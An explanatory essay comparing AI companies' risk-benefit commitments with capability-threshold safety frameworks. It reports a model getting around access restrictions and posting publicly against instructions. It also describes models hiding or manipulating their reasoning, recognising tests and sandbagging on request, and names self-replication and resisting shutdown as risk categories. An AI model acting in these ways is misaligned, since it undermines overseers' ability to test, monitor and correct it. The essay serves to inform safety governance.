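# Weighing risks against benefits or setting capability thresholds: two approaches in AI companies' safety commitments

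## What are the two approaches, and where did they come from?

Companies that build advanced AI models publish commitments about how they will limit the harm those models could do. These commitments draw on two approaches. Under the trade-off approach, a company promises to weigh risks against benefits case by case, without setting in advance a point at which it must take a particular action. Under the threshold approach, a company sets a level in advance, usually a model capability, and states what it must do once a model reaches that level. Companies that use thresholds set them out in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable ("frontier") models.

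A company might train a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write attacks that exploit them, all without human help. A criminal could use the model to shut down a hospital or a power grid, but software makers could also use it to find and fix flaws in their own products first.

Under the trade-off approach, the company estimates how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do, accounts for the precautions it can add, and weighs the remaining risk against the model's value to defenders and other users. It might then release the model widely, offer it only to a few security firms, or keep it back. Any of these choices would honour the promise, provided the company weighed the risks and benefits in good faith.

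Under the threshold approach, the company has done much of this thinking already. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded cyberattack ability from "low" to "critical". The model in the example would have scored at least "high", the grade for a model that can develop valuable attacks on hardened targets without human intervention. OpenAI said it would not deploy such a model until safeguards had lowered its score to "medium". If the model could do the same to all software, it would have scored "critical", and OpenAI would have needed safeguards that lowered the score to "high" before continuing development. The benefit to defenders was not a factor in these rules, but OpenAI could still consider it when choosing safeguards, since it noted that limiting a model to trusted parties might be enough mitigation.

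### The basic terms

Capability means what a model can do, whether or not it usually does it. A model that refuses to write an attack may still have the capability, because a thief who copied the model could train the refusal away. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used this definition in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which counted an ability if further work costing less than 1% of the original training would bring it out.

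Risk is the likelihood of a harm together with its size. It depends on more than the model, including who can use it and how well their targets can defend themselves, so the same capability can carry very different risks in different settings. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk at a given level of capability. For example, companies filter requests, monitor use, delay releases and protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

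A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers safeguards. For each threshold, the company makes an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place.

"Capability jump" needs a more exact definition, because models improve all the time and a threshold policy can allow for ordinary improvement. In its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that would have been needed to produce the model without improvements in training methods, so it counts better methods as well as more hardware.) Anthropic also aimed to leave a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute between the level that triggers an alarm in its tests and the dangerous level. A model that falls just short of the alarm at one test and grows fourfold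 by the next would still be a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 in effective compute below the dangerous level.

That arithmetic holds only while capability rises with compute at about the expected rate. A capability jump is a rise large enough to cross the safety margin between two successive assessments, so the model looks safe at one test and is past the dangerous level by the next, without warning to the company.

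### Weighing risk against benefit

The reasoning behind the trade-off approach is much older than AI. In the Flood Control Act of 1936, the US Congress backed flood works whose benefits would exceed their costs. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put a similar idea into algebra, in a negligence case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor. On his formula, an owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if

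B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. In 1981 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to regulate only where the benefits to society outweighed the costs.

AI companies took up this way of thinking in the general principles they published from 2018 on. In its June 2018 principles, Google promised to proceed with a technology that carried a material risk of harm only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, dated the company's "principled and human-centered approach" to 2016. Weighing risks against benefits suited many products of the time, because a company can observe, measure and correct the harm from a poor translation or a biased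 photo classifier after release.

Weighing risks against benefits suits rare disasters less well, because Hand's formula requires estimates of the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). A harbour can base these on records of past accidents, but nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's survey of its members' practices, describes risk estimates for frontier AI as more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering. When companies do produce numbers, they often get them by consulting experts. Two honest companies could therefore weigh the same model and reach opposite answers, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had broken its commitment.

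### Naming the level in advance

The threshold approach began with the researcher Paul Christiano and the nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's primer *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (26 September 2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. METR wanted developers to move from "broad caution-oriented principles" to specific commitments.

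One of its illustrations was a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would need a very reliable way to stop users from getting that help, and security strong enough to keep the weights from malicious actors. If it could not stop users this reliably, it would not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If its security was too weak, it would protect the weights as well as it could and build no more such models until its security was strong enough.

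METR expected conditional promises to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups disagree about when dangerous capabilities will appear, but they can agree on what should happen if those capabilities do appear. METR acknowledged that this argument depends on accurate tests. It warned that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of these capabilities without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

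Anthropic had adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before the primer came out, and credited Christiano and ARC Evals with the framework behind it. The company modeled the policy's structure on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models at the time at AI Safety Level 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves unaided. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic promised to define Level 4 before training any Level 3 model. It also committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate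 for its models' capabilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which changed much of the original. In an accompanying retrospective, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had written the original to handle risks that did not yet exist but might emerge rapidly. It had hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as conditions of launch, and that competitors would copy it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

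OpenAI's beta framework dates from 18 December 2023. It covered cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI planned to score each model in each category both with and without its safeguards. The score without safeguards would determine how tightly the company had to secure the model, and the score with them would determine whether it could deploy the model or develop it further. OpenAI also promised to forecast risks as well as measure them, because some safeguards, such as hardened security, take a long time to build. It called its risk levels speculative.

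Governments then helped spread the practice. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each one, and being prepared to pause if those mitigations are missing. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately mitigated them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

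The Seoul text lets companies base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards already in place, or the setting in which a model is deployed. A signatory could therefore adopt a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the likelihood and size of harm, and say little about what its models can do. Under the text, however, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Governments had not settled on their own thresholds either. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the UK government announced that 27 nations would work on shared ones.

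The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027 under the RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and set fines of up to $1 million for a developer's first failure to follow its own framework. But SB 53 and the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* refer only to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company largely chooses the level. It may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

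### Two ends of a range

Few real policies belong wholly to one approach. When Anthropic (2023) announced its safety levels, it said it had designed them to "strike a balance" between targeting catastrophic risk and encouraging beneficial uses. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. METR's primer contained a broader exception. A developer that judged the risk from its competitors unacceptably high, and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, might in some scenarios continue past its own limits, provided it told its staff, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Deciding whether to use either exception means weighing one risk against another.

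Frameworks also normally mix the two approaches. In its 2025 survey, the Frontier Model Forum found that they typically work in two steps. First, a capability threshold determines when closer scrutiny begins. The company then judges whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to deploy or train further, considering how well the safeguards will work and how resilient society is. The first step is a tripwire, while the second looks much more like the trade-off approach.

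Vague wording leaves companies more room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published policies and scored every one below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The policies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, so a company would still have to decide what those words meant once the model existed.

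Companies also differ on what they measure risk against. Some consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the comparison, reasoning that their dangers would not make its own models' dangers acceptable. By June 2025, OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The Frontier Model Forum warned that a fixed baseline can handicap a careful company while others press ahead, and that a moving one allows "risk creep", in which many small additions compound into a large one.

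Thresholds can also help companies weigh risks against benefits. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warned that without predefined thresholds, safety decisions may become "more ad hoc", which would make it harder to weigh benefits and risks. The California Legislature found that AI policy should balance the technology's benefits against its material risks, in the same act that requires companies to describe their thresholds. Neither the brief nor the act explains how to strike that balance, and the Forum's later survey left the question to public debate.

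How much the mixture matters depends on how suddenly capabilities grow. If a company can foresee a dangerous ability a year ahead, it has time to consult, argue and add safeguards under either approach. If the ability appears between one test and the next, the company has to find out quickly, and it needs a reason to act that is strong enough to outweigh the pressure of a launch date and a competitor's release. It therefore matters which approach gives the company prompt warning and which one forces it to act on that warning.

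## What does a company commit to when it promises to weigh risks against benefits?

Readers can assess a promise to weigh risks against benefits by asking what the company measures, who decides, what would count as a breach, and what happens if the next model is much stronger than the last. Google's AI Principles are a useful first example because Google has published two versions, and both contain a balancing test.

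### Google's principles in 2018 and 2025

Google published the first version of its AI Principles in June 2018. It listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of technology that the company would not pursue. Google would weigh risks against benefits only for the first of these, technology likely to cause overall harm. It ruled out the other three regardless of their benefits.

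Google's *AI Principles* took their present form on 4 February 2025.

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Proceed where Google believes likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides" | Develop and deploy "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Material risk of harm | Proceed only where benefits substantially outweigh risks, and add safety constraints | No separate test, but a general promise of testing, monitoring and safeguards |
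| Weapons | No weapons or other technology whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people | No ban |
| Surveillance | No technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No ban |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with those principles |

Google already had a balancing test in 2018, alongside its bans on weapons and surveillance. In 2025 it deleted those bans, so the test now covers those projects too. The change matters most to people who would bear a harm without sharing in the benefit. Under the 2018 ban, Google would have turned down a surveillance system that violated international norms, however many people it might protect. Under a balancing test, a large enough gain for the majority can outweigh the harm to the people under surveillance.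 Google's remaining promise on human rights might still rule the system out, but Google now presents that promise as an aim of its oversight and no longer as a ban.

In Google's *Responsible AI*, a post from the same day, the executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis gave their reasons: AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology almost as pervasive as the mobile phone, governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and democracies needed to lead in a global competition over AI. They said Google would always assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks".

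Google also dropped the word "only". In 2018 it said it would take on a material risk of harm only where the benefits were substantially greater. The 2025 sentence, under the heading "Bold innovation", describes what Google does, and readers have to infer that it won't proceed in other cases. ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*, an entry in an online tracker of company terms, recorded the same sentence on 24 September 2026, though the tracker's summary adds the word "only".

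Google's test is whether likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks, but it doesn't specify a unit, a time period or what "substantially" means. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Google explained that it identifies risks through research and expert consultation and sorts them into a taxonomy. An outsider can't tell from this how much benefit would offset those risks.

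Google itself decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The 2018 version of its AI Principles made this explicit with the words "we believe". The 2025 version omits those words but doesn't name anyone else to decide.

A breach of Google's old bans would have been fairly easy to recognise. A contract to build a weapon would have been strong evidence, although Google could have argued about the technology's "principal purpose". A breach of the balancing test would be much harder to show, because most of the evidence of how Google weighed the risks would be internal. Enforcement was uncertain from the start: CBS News reported in 2018, in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, that chief executive Sundar Pichai had not specified how the company would be accountable for keeping to its principles.

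If Google's next model were much more capable than its last, the principles would not require the company to pause or add any particular safeguard. Google would weigh the new model's risks against its benefits, as it did with the last one. Because this comparison includes only foreseeable risks, it would omit the danger from an unexpected ability until someone discovered that ability.

### Microsoft's six principles

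Microsoft's principles are more general. As of December 2026, Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft adopted them in 2018, after setting up a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts in 2017. The six principles contain no bans, but each comes with a question for designers, such as how a system might work well in conditions it was not originally intended for.

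Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* describes a design process that considers both the benefits and the potential harms of AI systems to society. This is a weaker promise than Google's, because a company can consider both and still release a product whose harms outweigh its benefits.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI coordinates these decisions, and its Responsible AI Standard turns the principles into guidance for engineers. The company also reviews sensitive uses, including Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory feature, which retains information about users between conversations. It is much easier to judge whether a product team followed the standard or skipped a review than whether a system treats people "fairly". The six principles apply equally to weak and strong models, so a sudden rise in capability would not change what they require.

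### Iterative deployment

OpenAI applies the trade-off approach through a routine it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a model, often to a small group at first, and watches what people do with it and what goes wrong. It then adjusts the model and its safeguards before releasing it more widely or moving on to a stronger one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for this approach on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work about as well as they can. It said a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt and to write regulations while the stakes were still relatively low.

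OpenAI set out the underlying theory in *How we think about safety and alignment* in March 2025. The company had previously seen the arrival of AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

These two views call for different precautions. If AGI arrives in a single leap, a developer can learn little about it from today's models and can only practise for it by treating weak models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, its 2019 language model. If progress is continuous, each model resembles the one before, and the developer can learn how to make the next one safe by watching the current one in use. On this view, OpenAI wrote, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

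Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI had released a smaller version of the model first, and Brundage argued that this gradual release was already an example of iterative deployment. If he is right, OpenAI was both being cautious and learning from use, so the episode is no reason to choose between them.

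OpenAI followed this routine in a more recent case, described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got around restrictions on what it could reach, which OpenAI's earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

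This is good evidence that a company can learn from use what it failed to learn from testing. But the failures were small enough to survive, and OpenAI had kept the model in-house. Even so, OpenAI could not undo everything. In one case, the model had posted something publicly against instructions, and outsiders had already used it.

OpenAI's 2025 statement covers measurement and who decides more fully than Google's or Microsoft's principles do. OpenAI said it would test for dangerous capabilities throughout training and deployment and keep learning from real-world use. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the outcome. On breaches, OpenAI promises "continuous calibration of risks and benefits" in the statement and leaves the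 criteria for deployment to the framework, so an outsider would need the framework to show that OpenAI had broken its word.

OpenAI accepted that a model's risks might one day become "unacceptable even relative to benefits". In that case, it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the model had developed. It also warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This warning matters most when capabilities jump, because the company can learn less from its last release about a model that is very different.

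### OpenAI's view since 2025

OpenAI still practises iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it one of the most important things the company had figured out and said the worry over GPT-2 was misplaced in retrospect. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reported that the new principles also let OpenAI change course, for example by giving users less power than it would like in exchange for more resilience. This is also a trade-off commitment, because OpenAI can revise the balance as circumstances change.

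By September, OpenAI's chief scientist sounded much less confident that progress would be manageable. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) expected the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" compared with the progress since 2023, when OpenAI first saw that it could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. Such an advance could still arrive over several releases, so he had not gone back to the idea of a single moment. But he described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and he wanted OpenAI's confidence in safety to limit how far it scales its models.

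Pachocki also reported a problem for iterative deployment, which works only if the company can see what goes wrong. OpenAI studies how its models behave in new situations mainly by reading their written reasoning. Its evaluations indicated that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because the models were getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at working without writing it down.

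Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Iterative deployment, by contrast, gathers much of its evidence after release. OpenAI has thus kept its 2025 method while accepting that learning from use is not enough for the models it now expects.

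### The case for weighing

The best argument for the trade-off approach is that a company can use everything it knows. Besides capability tests, which measure what a model can do under test conditions, it can consider anything else that affects the risk, including what happened after the last release. It can also change its decision the same day the evidence changes, without first rewriting a policy. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this argument, because no existing test covered the behaviour that led the company to pause.

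A company taking this approach also counts what is lost by waiting, which can include lives as well as money. Pachocki thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI systems. He thought there was little time to use the best models to secure critical computer systems.

A small calculation shows how a company could include that cost. Suppose a delay of m months costs users b dollars a month in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost L dollars. If the company can use the delay to build safeguards that lower the probability of catastrophe by d, waiting is worthwhile when

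d × L > b × m

Suppose a three-month delay costs $100 million a month in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 billion. The delay costs $300 million in total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points. A company that ignored the benefits would make the same decision whether the delay cost $300 million or $30 billion.

### Can a balancing test rule anything out?

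A company could also easily adjust those figures to reach the answer it wanted. If it estimated that the delay would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, it would release the model now, and if it estimated 0.4, it would wait. As with Hand's formula, the answer depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and here the company making the estimate profits from the release. Google's history also suggests that such a test leaves a company wide discretion. Google had almost the same test in 2018, alongside a ban on weapons that it has since dropped.

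Much depends on what the company does when the evidence is unclear. Fortune (2025) reported Brundage's wider complaint that OpenAI's statement favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Google's wording, taken literally, favours holding back unless the benefits are substantially greater than the risks. Neither company says how strong the evidence must be.

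The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, objected to how OpenAI handles uncertainty. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without doing so. MIRI said OpenAI treats the same uncertainty as a reason to proceed and learn along the way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, added that precautions that worked for one model can stop working when the next is different in kind, so a company that waits for visible harm will respond too late. Both objections are strongest where the first serious failure would be irreversible, and much weaker when a company gradually releases a model whose worst likely failures it can correct.

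Companies can change fixed rules too. Google deleted its ban on weapons, and Anthropic rewrote its threshold policy in 2026. But a company that deletes a rule has to do so in public. The Jersey Evening Post reported Google's revision the next day in *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). If a company instead starts giving more weight to benefits in its internal assessments, its published principles stay the same and a newspaper may have nothing to report.

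A better reply is that these companies do not rely on the balancing test alone. On the day it revised its principles, Google also published an updated Frontier Safety Framework, which includes a procedure for preventing the misuse of critical capabilities. It said that its product policies still contain outright prohibitions. OpenAI likewise said that its Preparedness Framework guides "hard tradeoffs". This answers the charge that the companies have no triggers for action, but only by relying on the threshold approach. If one of their models suddenly became much more capable, any fixed duty to act would come from those frameworks.

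## How does a capability-threshold policy work, and where can each step fail?

A threshold policy breaks one judgement, whether a model's benefits justify its risks, into several smaller ones. The company works out how a model could cause a disaster (the threat model), identifies the ability that would make this possible (the threshold), and tests its models for that ability. It then judges whether a model has reached the threshold, puts the required safeguards in place, and decides whether to continue training the model or release it. An error at one step can undo good work at the others. For example, a flawless biology test doesn't help if the danger turns out to be in cybersecurity.

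METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow mostly the same steps but differ on how much to decide in advance and what to do when the evidence is unclear.

### Recent versions of the three policies

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It dropped the beta version's "low" and "medium" grades, which had played no part in its decisions, and kept two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. Two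 weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that one of its models had reached Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity. The definition of Critical it used closely matches the one in version 2.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without further safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The new version adds tracked capability levels, for significant but less than severe harm, so that some precautions begin earlier. It also recommends stronger protection against insiders who might steal model weights. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against both kinds of level.

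Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. It kept the policy's original design, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic had already loosened that design twice. In October 2024, it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough below each threshold. In March 2025, it withdrew its promise to define the next safety level before building models at the current one, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not arrive grouped in levels.

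### Which disasters does the company plan for?

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

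Requiring capabilities to be measurable is practical, because a threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger anything. But some serious dangers are hard to measure. OpenAI puts several of these in "research categories", which have no High or Critical level. The categories include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to carry out a long attack without human direction, and to undermine the safeguards around it. OpenAI promises to study them, and some affect the safeguards it requires elsewhere, but none can halt a release on its own.

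In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for cyberattacks. It promised to keep studying cyberattacks and to test models before or after deployment, but it thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports that by February 2026 every member company of the Forum had named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, although thresholds for them were hard to set and test. If a model's hacking ability had jumped while version 2.2 was in force, the policy would not have required any predetermined safeguard in response. Anthropic would have had to weigh the risks and benefits at the time, as in the trade-off approach.

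### Putting the threshold into words

The three policies are easiest to compare on biology, since each has a threshold for it. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | High: meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats | CBRN uplift level 1: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | CBRN-3: significant help for people with basic technical training to obtain, make or deploy CBRN weapons |
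| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI | Online resources of 2023 |
| Other level | Critical, above it: help for experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or production of a biological threat without human intervention | Tracked level, below it: material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | CBRN-4, above it: substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes |
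| Due at the main threshold | High-standard security, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Recommended Security Level 2+, and an acceptable residual risk with a supporting safety case before external deployment | The "ASL-3" standards for security and deployment |

All three use a baseline set in the past or in a world without generative AI, which avoids the "risk creep" of a moving baseline. But none of them quantifies "meaningful", "significant" or "severe scale". If a model helps a biology graduate fix an experiment in a day instead of a month, reasonable assessors could disagree about whether it has reached any of these thresholds.

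*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found the same problem in the newest thresholds. The tracked and critical levels for CBRN differ only in whether the harm is significant or severe, and Google DeepMind does not explain the difference. The reviewer also found the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness "notably vague". A model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The reviewer considered this arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but could not tell which tests would determine whether a model had reached it.

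OpenAI has published two definitions of serious harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of casualties, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Yet the top two biology tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the High and Critical descriptions from the *Preparedness Framework*. Using the same descriptions for such different amounts of harm suggests that OpenAI did not calculate the thresholds from expected casualties.

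A threshold can also be defined so that it is reached too late. Google DeepMind's first critical level for AI research applies once a model "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, so the faster progress has already begun by then. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a similar lagging indicator, which is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. But it also includes a leading indicator, a research agent better than any human scientist. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy counted projected as well as observed acceleration. These differences matter because automated research is one possible cause of a sudden jump in capabilities.

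### What the tests measure

Companies can't directly test whether a model would help someone kill people, so they test proxies. In biology, OpenAI asks expert-written questions about five stages of creating a threat, from the initial idea to the release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. It also checks whether a model can work with outside tools, for example to order materials online. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and for each one it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a study in a physical laboratory or an assessment by outside experts.

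Proxy tests are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about growing a virus is very unlikely to guide a novice through the work, but one that answers them all might still fail to help, because much of the skill lies in handling equipment and noticing what has gone wrong. OpenAI says that some of its own evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model is above it. As models improve and pass the easy tests, a company loses the evidence of safety that was easiest to get before it has any firm evidence of danger. It can then spend longer on harder tests or treat the model as dangerous until it knows more.

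### Bringing out the most a model can do

Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model might fail a task because it refuses, because the tester worded the request badly, or because it lacks a scaffold, which is software that lets it search the web, run code and check its own work. An attacker might solve all of these problems, so OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, on the highest settings and with the best scaffolds available. In version 2.2, Anthropic assumed that attackers might steal the weights and promised to test models without their safety training.

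Even so, someone may find a better technique after the test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much difference this makes. They surveyed published techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools, prompting it better or having it choose among several answers. For each technique, they calculated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

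These figures come from models of 2023 and earlier, and each applies to particular tasks, so a company cannot simply multiply them together. But they are large compared with the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A single good technique discovered after a model's release could use up most or all of that margin. OpenAI likewise treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests, but it cannot recall released or stolen weights.

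### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can when tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, and by October 2026 Google DeepMind was treating test awareness and deliberate underperformance as a separate topic in its biology assessment.

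A model that recognises a capability test distorts the result only if it also deliberately does worse than it could. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while still doing well on harmless ones. This is evidence that models can underperform selectively when asked, but not that they are inclined to do so unprompted.

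Testers can partly address underperformance by fine-tuning the model on examples of the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover it in full. A finding of "not dangerous" therefore deserves more trust if the testers had good examples to train on and still could not get the model to perform. Examples are scarce for some tasks, such as building a new pathogen, and no human can demonstrate others, so the same finding deserves less trust in those cases. If OpenAI cannot overcome a model's underperformance, its framework allows it to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

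When a model can recognize tests, findings about how it tends to behave become less reliable than findings about what it can do. A tester can train a model to show its skill, but training it to behave badly reveals little about what it would have done without that training. Companies rely on findings about behavior. Google DeepMind, for example, can accept a model that has reached the company's stealth threshold if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. A model could pass that assessment even if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

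### How large a jump can a test schedule absorb?

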